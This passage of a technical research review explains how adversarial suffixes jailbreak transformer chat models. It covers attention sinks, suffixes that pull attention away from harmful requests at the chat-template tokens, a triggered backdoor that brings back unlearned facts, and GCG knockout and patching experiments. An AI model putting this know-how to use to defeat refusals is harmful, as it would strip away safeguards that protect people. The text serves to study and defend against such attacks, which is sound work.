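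Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit that no prompt can exceed, however long it is. The proof uses the Lipschitz bound that doesn't depend on context length. If a prompt is treated as a distribution of mass over a bounded region, only a limited number of distributions differ noticeably, and adding tokens can't increase that number indefinitely. They present this as a formal proof that transformers degrade with long contexts. But the bound is exponential in the size of the scores, so the limit may be far too high to explain failures at the context lengths people use.

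Other researchers have proved that some specially built transformers can approximate any function of a given smoothness, given the right prompt. Meyer and colleagues calculate that for one of these constructions, memorizing just two pairs would take a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ tokens. Their own limits apply to any transformer, including those with a causal mask, but don't account for layer normalization.

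These limits matter little for attacks. Memorizing a thousand unrelated answers takes a long prompt, but an attacker often needs only one change in the model's behaviour, such as making it start its reply with agreement instead of a refusal.

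## How the effect of an inserted token passes through later layers

Most of the results so far concern a single attention layer. A chat model has dozens, and an inserted token can affect other tokens' vectors in every one of them. Under a causal mask, it can change any vector after the insertion point but none before it, at any layer.

### First or last

A token inserted at the front can change the representations of all later tokens from the first layer on. The last position, where the model predicts the next token, can attend to the inserted token directly. It can also be affected indirectly, when a token in between attends to the inserted token in an early layer and the last position attends to that in-between token in a later layer.

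A token inserted at the end of the input affects the prediction more directly, because the model predicts the next token from that token's own vector. An adversarial suffix is almost at the end, with only the chat-template tokens between it and the reply.

The number of indirect routes grows quickly with distance. At each layer, a route either stays at its position or moves to a later one. A model with 32 layers has 376,992 routes from a token to a position five places later, and about $10^{59}$ to a position 1,000 places later. Most of them carry almost none of the token's effect, because the strength of a route depends on the product of the attention weights along it.

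So a token at the front has many more routes to the reply than one at the end. But when Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized adversarial strings for both positions in five chat models in *Beyond Suffixes*, neither position was consistently stronger. Strings at the end received attention mainly in later layers, and strings at the front mainly in earlier ones. In successful attacks from the front, the tokens of the request still received more attention than the adversarial tokens in most layers.

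This pattern could arise if early layers write the string's effect into the vectors of the request and later layers pick it up by attending to the request. In that case, the attention an inserted token receives in late layers understates its influence. But the same pattern would appear if the string worked without receiving much attention in any layer.

### Residual connections, normalization and products of constants

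In a model that normalizes at the start of each layer, layer $\ell$ turns the vector $x$ at a position into

$$x+f_\ell(N(x)),$$

where $N$ is the normalization and $f_\ell$ is the attention or feed-forward computation. For an attention layer, $f_\ell$ also depends on the other positions. Suppose an insertion has changed $x$ by $\delta$. The residual connection passes $\delta$ on in full, and $f_\ell$ adds its own response to it. A disturbance therefore stays in the residual stream until some later layer happens to write its opposite.

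Normalization determines how strongly later layers respond to a disturbance $\delta$. If a vector's entries typically have size 1 in an early layer and 10 in a late one, dividing by that size makes the same $\delta$ a tenth as large in the late layer as in the early one. Vectors in the residual stream usually grow in norm as layers add to them, so a disturbance that stays the same size shrinks relative to the rest of the vector. The disturbance can also grow, because each layer's response to it is added to the stream, as in the BERT test by Bombari and Mondelli.

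Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid bound on the total effect, but it is usually far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave both numbers unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With sixteen such pairs, the product is $10^{32}$ and the true constant is still 1.

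Real layers don't cancel this neatly. But each layer's constant describes the direction it stretches most, at the input where it stretches most, and the previous layer may never produce that direction or that input. Multiplying the layers' Jacobians at an actual prompt and taking the norm of the result gives the whole model's local Lipschitz constant there. This constant again covers only small changes to existing vectors. The product of the separate layers' constants is useful only if training keeps each of them close to 1.

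### Attention sinks as a brake

Attention sinks usually form at the first token, which is often a fixed marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they slow down mixing. Each attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors can become nearly identical, so that the model can't tell the tokens apart.

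To measure mixing, they ask how much the vector $v_j^{(L)}$ at position $j$ after $L$ layers responds to a small change in the vector $v_i^{(0)}$ of token $i$ at the start. Their bound adds up all routes from $i$ to $j$:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{routes}}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

Here $k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}$ are the positions along a route, and $C$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus a term for the residual connection if the step stays at the same position.

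Suppose the first token is an attention sink that takes 80% of the attention in every head, leaving 20% for the other tokens. If the sink were removed and the others kept their proportions, each of their weights would be five times as large, and the product of the weights along a path with three attention steps would be 125 times as large. Because the sink comes first, the causal mask prevents its vector from depending on any later token, so attention to the sink carries no effect from a token inserted after it. A sink in the middle of the text could pass on changes from the tokens before it.

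However, the bound only weakly supports the argument, so the case for sinks depends on experiments. The bound leaves out normalization, and with $C=2$ and 32 layers, the factor in front of the sum is more than four billion. A more serious problem for inserted tokens is that it treats the attention weights as fixed. This drops the key and query terms of the attention Jacobian and leaves only the value term, even though a token gains attention through its key.

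Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare, replaced "greatest" with "best", which kept the number of tokens the same, and compared the vectors at every layer before and after the replacement. The change stayed fairly contained with the beginning marker in place, but affected the other tokens' vectors much more without it. In another test, on sums with more and more terms, the final vectors stayed further apart when the marker was present, and the gap grew with the length of the prompt.

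The Shakespeare test used one pair of prompts and swapped a word instead of inserting one. Deleting the marker may also have damaged the model in other ways. When the same researchers trained small models with a fixed marker at the front, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 90.84% to 0.05% but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely tokens and choosing among 1,900. A model in that state might be unusually sensitive to a changed word for reasons unrelated to mixing.

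Evidence from training fits the argument better. If sinks control mixing, they should be more common in models that handle longer texts and have more layers. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. The models reached similar losses. At a context length of 128 tokens there were almost no sinks, and they became much more common at longer lengths. The Llama 3.1 models show a similar trend with size:

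| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

A head counts as having a strong sink if the first token gets more than 0.8 of its attention, averaged over the first 64 tokens of 170 texts.

Other explanations could also account for the trend. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and describes several. The most influential is that softmax weights must sum to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to add, so the head can put its weight on a token with a very small value vector and output almost nothing. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, which has the smallest value vector. A larger model may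 simply have more specialized heads that are idle on any given text. This explanation is compatible with the one about mixing, since an idle head mixes almost no information between tokens.

Sinks reduce the attention weight of ordinary inserted tokens much more than that of high-scoring ones. If a sink has 80% of the weight before the insertion, an inserted token whose exponentiated score equals the non-sink tokens' total gets 17% of the weight, compared with 50% without the sink. A token with a score 4.6 points higher still gets 95%, compared with 99% without the sink.

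### When ordinary tokens become sinks

Earlier researchers had found that a chat model asked to repeat a word many times may drift into unrelated text, including passages from its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure, mainly in LLaMA-2, to a malfunction in the circuit that creates attention sinks.

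They found that the model builds a sink in two stages. In the first attention layer, the relevant heads usually attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so the causal mask forces it to attend to itself. The layer's output there therefore differs from its output at every other position, which marks the token as first. In an early feed-forward layer, one or two neurons then respond to this difference and add very large values to the token's vector. Later layers attend heavily to that vector. When the researchers switched these neurons off, the vector's length largely returned to normal.

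The first layer detects the first token only as a token that attends to nothing but itself, and a long run of identical tokens looks almost the same. By the insertion formula, the share of attention on the tokens before the run shrinks toward zero as the number of copies grows. The copies all have the same value in the first layer, so their average is also that value. At the last copy, the head's output therefore approaches what it would be if the token stood alone.

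Yona and colleagues prove that, in a whole transformer, when a fixed beginning is followed by ever more copies of one token, the final vector converges to the one that token would have on its own. The proof covers any bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys. In LLaMA-2, the effect was already clear at lengths the model can handle. The neurons that enlarge the first token's vector also enlarge those of the copies, and these ordinary tokens receive as much attention as a real attention sink.

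This is attention capture on the scale of a whole model. There are enough inserted tokens to outweigh the instruction together, even if no single token has a high attention score at the start, and the sink circuit then strengthens the effect. The tokens don't have to be repeated either, because some sequences of different tokens activate the same head and produce the same mark. A filter that checks only for repeated words would miss those sequences.

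Holding the responsible neuron at its ordinary value at every position after the first stopped the repeated tokens from becoming sinks. Across five standard benchmarks and three models, this changed scores by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. So, at least in these models, a defence against false sinks needn't remove the real sink at the first token.

It is less clear how a false sink leads to the wrong output. A normal sink contributes little content, so a run of false sinks might cause errors mainly by taking attention away from the instruction. Yona and colleagues do not settle how false sinks cause a model to reproduce training data. They also found that some tokens don't become sinks however often they appear, and that the detailed behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to LLaMA-2.

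An attacker with access to training can use an attention sink more deliberately. Su and colleagues describe an attack on models trained to "forget" certain facts, in which a hidden trigger brings the facts back. The trigger worked at the start of the prompt, where it coincided with the sink, but failed in the middle or at the end. The model had been trained to respond to the trigger, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could find such a string for an unmodified model.

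### A different circuit in GPT-2

Sinks arise in different ways in different models. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest GPT-2 model, which adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. This bias gives each token an extra score that is the same for every later query, and the extra score is far larger for the first token than for any other. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector that encodes position 1 into one with a few huge entries, and the key matrices of later layers map those entries onto the direction of the query bias.

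An experiment tested this account by changing one part at a time and measuring how strongly tokens in the second half of a text attended to the first position. It used 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens.

| Change to the model | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
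| Blank out the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Cut the three key-matrix columns that read the huge entries | 0.367 |
| Cut three random columns instead | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the first token becomes the attention sink because of its position, and its identity hardly matters. A word inserted at the front of the text should therefore become the new sink. It would receive more than half of the attention in the deeper layers but probably still add little to the output. A high attention weight alone is thus poor evidence that an inserted token strongly affects the model's output.

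A token elsewhere could also attract attention through the query bias, because a key that points along the bias gets a higher score at every later position. An attacker would still need a real token whose vector produces such a key in many heads.

Sinks also form in architectures that lack the query bias, the feed-forward layers or the position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that if a designer removes one of these parts, training may rebuild a sink from others.

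### Models without sinks

Several recent designs sharply reduce attention sinks. Su and colleagues describe gated attention, used in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, which multiplies a head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. In one comparison, it cut the first token's average share of the attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash instead add a learned number $b$ to the denominator of the softmax, so a head can leave part of its attention unassigned. A simpler version with $b$ fixed at 1 lowered the first token's share from 65% to 3.3%.

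These changes may not work the same way at every scale. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, didn't see the published effect of gating in models of about a million parameters. Changing the training objective alone removed almost all of the sink. Results from models that small are weak evidence about a chat model, but they fit the view that a sink depends on more than one component.

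Removing the visible sink doesn't necessarily remove its damping effect. With $b$ in the denominator, an inserted token with score $s$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{s}}{b+Z+e^{s}},$$

where $Z$ is again the sum of the exponentials of the existing scores. This is exactly what it would get if the text contained a sink with score $\ln b$. If $b$ is large, the design holds back an ordinary inserted token just as a real sink would, and a token with a high enough score still gets through.

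A gate $g$ multiplies the head's output. If an inserted token has weight $\alpha$ and value $v$, and the old output is $o$, the gate reduces the change in output from $\alpha(v-o)$ to $g\,\alpha(v-o)$. With $g=0.05$, the change is at most 5% of $v-o$, even if the token takes all the attention. A high score can draw attention away from a sink, but it can't raise this limit. However, the gate depends on the vector at the current position, which an inserted token may already have changed in an earlier layer. And where the gate is open, there is no sink to reduce the inserted token's attention weight.

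Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured how a trained gate changes the effect of attention sinks. They ran sixteen 512-token texts through a gated model, Qwen-1B, and compared the attention output just before and just after the gate. Before the gate, the strongest pattern of variation across token positions often matched the attention that the sinks received. After the gate, the match was much weaker. On standardized outputs, patterns closely tied to sinks kept 74% of their variation, while weakly tied ones kept 94.5%. These figures concern sinks already in the text, so they don't show how a gate changes the effect of an inserted token.

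Researchers don't yet know whether removing sinks raises or lowers a model's sensitivity to inserted tokens. The Gemma experiment suggests that removing them might raise sensitivity, but that model had learned to rely on its sink, while a gated model learns to work without one. The Qwen-1B measurements hint that sensitivity might fall, since a gate that weakens the effect of a sink might also weaken the effect of an inserted token. The safety research that Su and colleagues list includes attacks that exploit sinks and defences that add them, but no test of inserted tokens on models designed to have no sinks. Researchers could test this directly by training two models that differ only in the gate, inserting the same tokens into both, and comparing how much their predictions change.

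## The general smoothness account and what it predicts

The general smoothness account attributes attacks to steepness in high dimension rather than to attention. It came from work on images and predates the transformer.

### Origins in image classification

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer the researchers had chosen. In AlexNet, a leading convolutional network of the time, the average change was about 0.65% of a pixel's full range. Random noise did far less harm, so the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under noise that made the images hardly readable, but fell to zero under optimized changes about a sixteenth as large.

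"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" suggested that adversarial examples may exist because small changes to a network's input can cause large changes in its output. It calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. However, the paper warned that large upper bounds don't prove that successful attacks exist.

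Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear function is vulnerable if it has enough inputs. Suppose a classifier computes a score from a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which is 150,528 numbers, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each number by 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.00007 to the score, and the total is

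$$150{,}528\times0.007\times0.01\approx10.5 .$$

If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically total about 0.03. With 100 inputs, even perfectly aligned changes would total only 0.007.

The function in this example is not very steep, with a Lipschitz constant of 3.9 in the Euclidean norm. But the 150,528 tiny changes together have a Euclidean length of 2.7, and 3.9 × 2.7 is again about 10.5.

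The sum explains how small changes can accumulate, but it doesn't accurately predict a deep network's response. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions this kind of attack uses.

A newer version of the account concerns the volume of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of this set. For small images of 3,072 numbers, the dimension was about 3,060 in an ordinary classifier, while natural photographs of one class span only about 20 dimensions. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to attack. The sets had nearly full dimension in both a convolutional network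 and CLIP, an image-and-text model whose image encoder is a transformer, so the pattern doesn't depend on attention.

### Controlling a language model through a few vectors

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) applied the idea to language models by changing their internal vectors instead of their text. The expanded version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), adds detail on attacks that replace tokens.

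In these experiments, the model first converts a prompt into embeddings. The attacker then adds freely chosen vectors to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens, and an optimizer adjusts them for 300 steps to make the model predict a string of random target tokens. Fort repeats this with longer and longer targets and records the length $t_{\max}$ at which the success rate falls to 50%. The results for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 2,048 numbers per token, are:

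| Tokens whose vectors the attacker controls | Length of target at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 124 |
| 2 | 262 |
| 3 | 403 |
| 4 | 511 |
| 8 | 910 |

The growth is close to linear. If the attacker controls only a fraction $f$ of each vector's entries, or if the same added vectors must work for $n$ prompts at once, the target length shrinks in proportion:

$$t_{\max}=\frac{\kappa f a}{n}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one controlled token can determine. For Pythia-1.4B, it is between 119 and 128, depending on which experiments are included in the fit.

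The success rate is the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct earlier ones, so at $t_{\max}$ it still gets about half of them wrong. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Progressive Cramming* that even a few such errors can keep a model from reproducing a passage. They optimized a single vector, placed in front of the text, to make the model reproduce it. Vectors that scored about 99% when the model was given the correct earlier tokens reproduced less than 1% of the passage when it had to continue from its own output, because the errors fell on the first two tokens. When the researchers instead lengthened the target one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each step, a single vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens without a mistake.

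Those passages came from books, which a language model can partly predict by itself. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, also used random words. At a required accuracy of 99%, one inserted vector could encode 792 tokens of random words in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 in Pythia-1.4B, which is close to Fort's figure. Capacity again grew almost linearly with the number of vectors.

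Fort also compares models by counting bits. A token vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so fixing 128 output tokens takes about 2,000 bits. An attacker who fixes 128 tokens by changing one token vector therefore controls about 16 input bits for every output bit fixed.

| Model | Numbers per token | Output tokens per controlled token | Input bits per output bit |
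|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |

Within the Pythia family, model size varies by a factor of 40, but the ratio varies by less than a factor of two. Fort calls the ratio remarkably stable, but it is less stable across the other models. Phi-1 has vectors the same size as Pythia-1.4B's but needs three times as many input bits. Kuratov and colleagues likewise found that models of about a billion parameters could encode between 128 and 512 tokens in one vector, and they attribute much of the difference to training.

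Replacing tokens gives an attacker far less control than changing their vectors. In Pythia-70M, Fort tried every token in the vocabulary at one position after another and kept the best each time. Fixing one output token took about 12 replaced tokens, and fixing four took about 33. Overall, the attacker needed roughly eight input tokens per output token. Changing a token's vector fixed about 200 times as much output as replacing the token, but a vector has about 525 times as many bits. Per bit, the two attacks differ only by a factor of 2.6. That is good agreement for such a simple theory, although the result comes from one very small model and the search may have missed better tokens.

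### The ratio of input to output dimension

Fort explains these results geometrically. Each possible output corresponds to a region of the input space. Fort argues that if there are fewer outputs than input dimensions, the regions for all the outputs commonly border one another, so a small change to the input can reach any of them. An image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes, for example, has far fewer outputs than input dimensions. With more outputs than dimensions, most regions can't border one another, and attacks should be harder to find.

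Taken literally, this picture doesn't fit the language models. In Pythia-70M, the attacker could fix about 24 output tokens by controlling one token vector. On this picture, forcing even one should be hard, because the vector has 512 dimensions and there are 50,304 possible next tokens. Counting bits instead of dimensions works better, because the vector has 8,192 bits and a token only 15.6.

But once both sides are in bits, part of the law is true of any function. An attacker who can force any of $N$ outputs needs at least $N$ different inputs, and so at least as many input bits as output bits. The informative finding is that real models come within a factor of about 15 to 50 of this limit. Fort's optimizer can also move the vectors any distance, so the experiments measure how many choices an attacker has, and a fairly smooth function could give the same results.

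The bit count suggests why a short suffix might be enough for an attack. Kuratov and colleagues found that the capacity of a vector depends on how unpredictable the text is to the model, not on the length of the text. Suppose a chat model begins its reply with agreement once in a thousand times. Making this the usual reply takes about 10 bits. At eight input bits per output bit, the attacker needs about 80 bits, or five tokens.

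This estimate is very rough because it applies a ratio for random text in a tiny model to refusals in a chat model. The experiments by Bhargava and colleagues also count against it, since the number of control tokens needed hardly depended on how unlikely the target was at first.

### Difficulties with text

An attacker can change every pixel value in an image slightly. Tokens are separate points, so the smallest possible change to a prompt is to replace, delete or insert a whole token. This makes it much harder to combine many small changes that all push in the same direction. Suppose the vocabulary consists of 50,000 random vectors with 2,048 entries each, and the attacker wants the one that points furthest in a particular direction. The best token will typically reach only about 9% as far in that direction as a freely chosen vector of the same length.

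Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that searches over text are inefficient for this reason, and that people still find stronger attacks than automatic methods do.

Some newer models do use continuous inputs, and the general account applies to them without adjustment. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied eight models that reason in vectors instead of words. All of them lost at least 80% of their performance under attack. The text models among them were also more vulnerable than an ordinary reasoning model to some of the attacks.

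An adversarial suffix, by contrast, is not a small change in any embedding norm. Even if the original prompt is padded with zeros to make the lengths equal, adding 20 tokens to a 100-token request produces a change with a Euclidean norm about 45% of the request's, assuming all token vectors have the same norm. A function can respond strongly to a change of that size without being steep.

Rando and colleagues point out a deeper difference between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on chat models. Limiting the size of an image attack ensures that the picture still shows the same thing, since a classifier that answers "dog" after a cat is replaced with a dog is correct. A chat model should never produce harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so there is no reason to count only prompts close to some original. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026)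 adds that attacks on language models need not be small because they exploit the models' ability to follow instructions. This third explanation does not depend on steepness or attention capture.

### Finding a distance for text

Defenders of the general account can reply that a suffix is small in some other distance, such as edit distance. Inside the network, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a distance that measures an insertion by the length of the inserted vector, and they multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants under this distance. On a dataset of fake and genuine news, one of their convolutional classifiers was provably correct under any two character edits for 75.33% of the texts. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives similar guarantees for a classifier that combines its answers on copies of a text with parts randomly deleted.

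These methods show that smoothness under edit distance is usable for text, but adding a ten-character suffix already takes ten edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also point out that one edit can change how a text splits into tokens, which makes their method harder to extend to transformers.

The number of suffix tokens is another possible measure. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trains models to resist suffixes of one length and tests them on longer ones. For a simplified transformer, it proves a bound on the remaining risk that grows with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is the suffix length. If the test suffixes become four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffixes keeps this ratio the same.

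With either measure, calling a model "steep" may just restate the fact to be explained, that a few added tokens change the output a lot. As the work on word sensitivity showed, a useful model also has to be steep in this sense, because one word can reverse an instruction.

Activation space avoids this problem, because an ordinary norm can measure how far a suffix shifts the vectors of the template tokens. Steepness, as in the general account, explains some of the suffix's effect if the shift is small in early layers and later layers amplify it, but little if the first few layers already produce a large shift.

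### How both accounts could be true

Inserted tokens affect other positions only through attention, so any steep response at those positions must pass through attention. Attention capture could therefore be how a general weakness of neural networks appears in transformers.

The vectors that Tarasov and colleagues optimized fit this description. Each vector determines hundreds of output tokens and receives 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers. To test whether that attention matters, the researchers blocked it in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a time. Blocking it in the earliest layers badly damaged the reproduction of the text, but blocking it in the later layers, where the vector received the most attention, made almost no difference.

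The vector also interfered with other tasks, lowering accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 62% to 41% with the original text still in the prompt. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored the accuracy. So the vector interfered through attention in those early layers, rather than in the layers where it received the most attention. Real suffix tokens may behave differently, since an attacker can't choose their vectors freely.

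If inserted tokens could no longer capture attention, the attention-capture account predicts that most attacks would stop working, whereas the general smoothness account predicts that attackers would soon find new ones.

### Five predictions

| Test | Attention-capture account | General smoothness account |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the inserted tokens in a few heads | Stops the attack if these are the heads they capture | Weakens the attack slightly, whichever heads one chooses |
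| Move the inserted tokens | Attacks work best where the positions that shape the reply attend to them most | All positions work about equally well if the attacker searches again for each |
| Lengthen the rest of the context | A given string becomes weaker | Little effect if the attacker controls the same number of tokens |
| Remove attention from the architecture | Attacks become much harder | Attacks stay about as easy in models of similar width and training |
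| Lower the Lipschitz constant | Helps only if it limits the attention that inserted tokens can take | Helps wherever in the network the reduction comes from |

Blocking attention to the inserted tokens only in the heads they capture, and comparing the result with blocking it in an equal number of other heads, can help separate the accounts. Blocking it in every head and layer would make the attack fail under either account, because the inserted tokens can affect the reply only through attention.

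A longer context dilutes the influence of a given string, but the capture threshold grows only logarithmically with context length, so an attacker who searches again might find a string that reaches it. A fair test should therefore include both the old string and one found by a new search.

Removing attention is the most direct test, but its result could still be ambiguous. If attacks work just as well on a recurrent network without attention, then they don't require attention. They could still require some broader kind of capture, because a few tokens might dominate the network's internal state much as they dominate attention.

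The prediction about the Lipschitz constant assumes that the model's margins don't shrink too, since the guaranteed radius depends on both. If the attention-capture account is right, flattening the feed-forward layers should help little, while limiting attention scores should help even if the whole model's constant stays the same. A penalty on the local Lipschitz constant could miss the problem, because a head that one token has fully captured barely responds to small changes in its scores.

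## What adversarial suffixes do to attention in chat models

If the attention-capture account is right, an adversarial suffix should draw attention away from the request, and preventing this should make the attack fail. Several groups have tested this in chat models by measuring how much attention the suffix receives, blocking that attention, or copying internal vectors from a successful attack into a failed one. The most thorough of these studies is by Ben-Tov and colleagues, but earlier work on how chat models refuse had already provided some evidence.

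### An early hint from one suffix

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran harmful and harmless requests through chat models and averaged the residual-stream vectors at the template tokens for each set. They call the difference between the two averages the refusal direction, and they tested it in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction from every vector sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

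"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines the effect of appending one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat to 128 harmful requests. With no suffix, or with a random one of the same length, the vector at the last token of the chat template pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, it looked much like the vector for a harmless request. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction now contributed far less, and their attention had moved from the request to the suffix.

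Attention capture would produce this pattern. But the experiment showed only that the shift in attention and the loss of refusal occurred together, and didn't test whether the first caused the second. It also covered a single suffix on a single small model, which Arditi and colleagues list as a limitation. They also mention a conflicting earlier study, which found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

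### Suffixes of very different strength

Ben-Tov and colleagues used a much larger set of 1,200 suffixes. They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma2-2B, a chat model with about two billion parameters, and collected suffixes from intermediate steps as well as the final ones. Each run targeted one harmful request. They then paired each suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A separate model graded each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it fulfilled the harmful request. A grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success and a grade of at most 0.35 as a failure. For some tests, they also used 100 suffixes on each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

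A suffix's universality is the share of the 741 requests on which it succeeds. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, although the search for each one targeted only a single request. The best worked on 20% to 60%.

GCG optimizes a suffix only to make the reply start with agreement, but many suffixes also affect something other than those first few words. When the researchers wrote the agreeing opening into the reply themselves, many suffixes still raised the success rate above what the same opening achieved with a meaningless filler in place of the suffix.

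### Blocking attention from the suffix

Attention knockout stops one group of tokens from attending to another by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied it in every layer to 1,000 successful attacks. They blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix and counted how many attacks failed.

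When the template tokens could not attend to the suffix, the attack nearly always failed. Blocking the other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, stopped only some attacks.

The causal mask helps explain the first of these results, because it prevents the suffix from changing the request's vectors. When the template tokens can't attend to the suffix either, their vectors are the same as they would be without it, apart from a shift in position. The model therefore starts its reply much as it would for the plain request, usually with a refusal.

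In the tests that fix the start of the reply, the reply tokens can still attend directly to the suffix, so the attack has a chance to recover. When the researchers began the reply with spaces, punctuation, extra template tokens or a single word of agreement, the knockout still stopped almost every attack. When they began it with a full opening phrase of agreement, the knockout stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. So the template tokens carry something that affects the reply well beyond its first word, and the suffix's direct effect on the reply usually can't replace it.

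Knockout locates the effect but doesn't measure how much attention the suffix captures, because it would stop the attack even if the suffix had received only a small share of the attention weight.

### Copying vectors from a successful attack

Activation patching tests the same route by copying some of a model's internal vectors from its run on one prompt into its run on another. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same harmful request, but one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. While the model processed the failed prompt, they replaced each attention layer's output at the template tokens with the output from the successful run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Extending the replacement to the first few words of the reply raised the success rate a little further.

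Since the feed-forward layers process each position separately, replacing every attention output at a position makes its residual stream identical to the one in the successful run. The first word of the reply must therefore be the same too. The experiment shows that the rest of the reply usually follows, even though the only suffix it can attend to had failed.

A few template tokens therefore hold most of what the attack needs, which is why Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow. But the patch copies everything attention brought to those tokens, including whatever came from the request. It also can't separate the size of the suffix's contribution from its content.

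### How much of the output comes from the suffix

To measure the size, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score. At the last template token, an attention layer's output $y$ is a sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. Token $i$'s contribution $c_i$ is its value multiplied by its attention weight, passed through the head's output matrix and added up over the heads. The dominance of a group of tokens $G$ is

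$$D_G=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in G}c_i\right)\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

A group's score is the share of the output that the group contributes, measured along the output's direction. All tokens' scores add up to 1, but a group can score above 1 if the other tokens' combined contribution is in the opposite direction.

The three-token example with a fourth token inserted shows how dominance differs from attention weight. The inserted token has a weight of 0.831 and a value of (−1, 0), and the output is (−0.703, 0.057). Its dominance is 1.17, and the three original tokens have a combined dominance of −0.17. With a value of (0, 0), the inserted token would have the same weight but zero dominance. An attention sink is close to this second case, so dominance distinguishes a sink from a token that controls the output.

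Ben-Tov and colleagues first compared two suffixes on the same harmful request. The attack failed with a meaningless filler suffix. When they used a successful GCG suffix, the request's share of the output began to fade after layer 7. The suffix dominated after layer 15 and supplied nearly all of the output in some layers.

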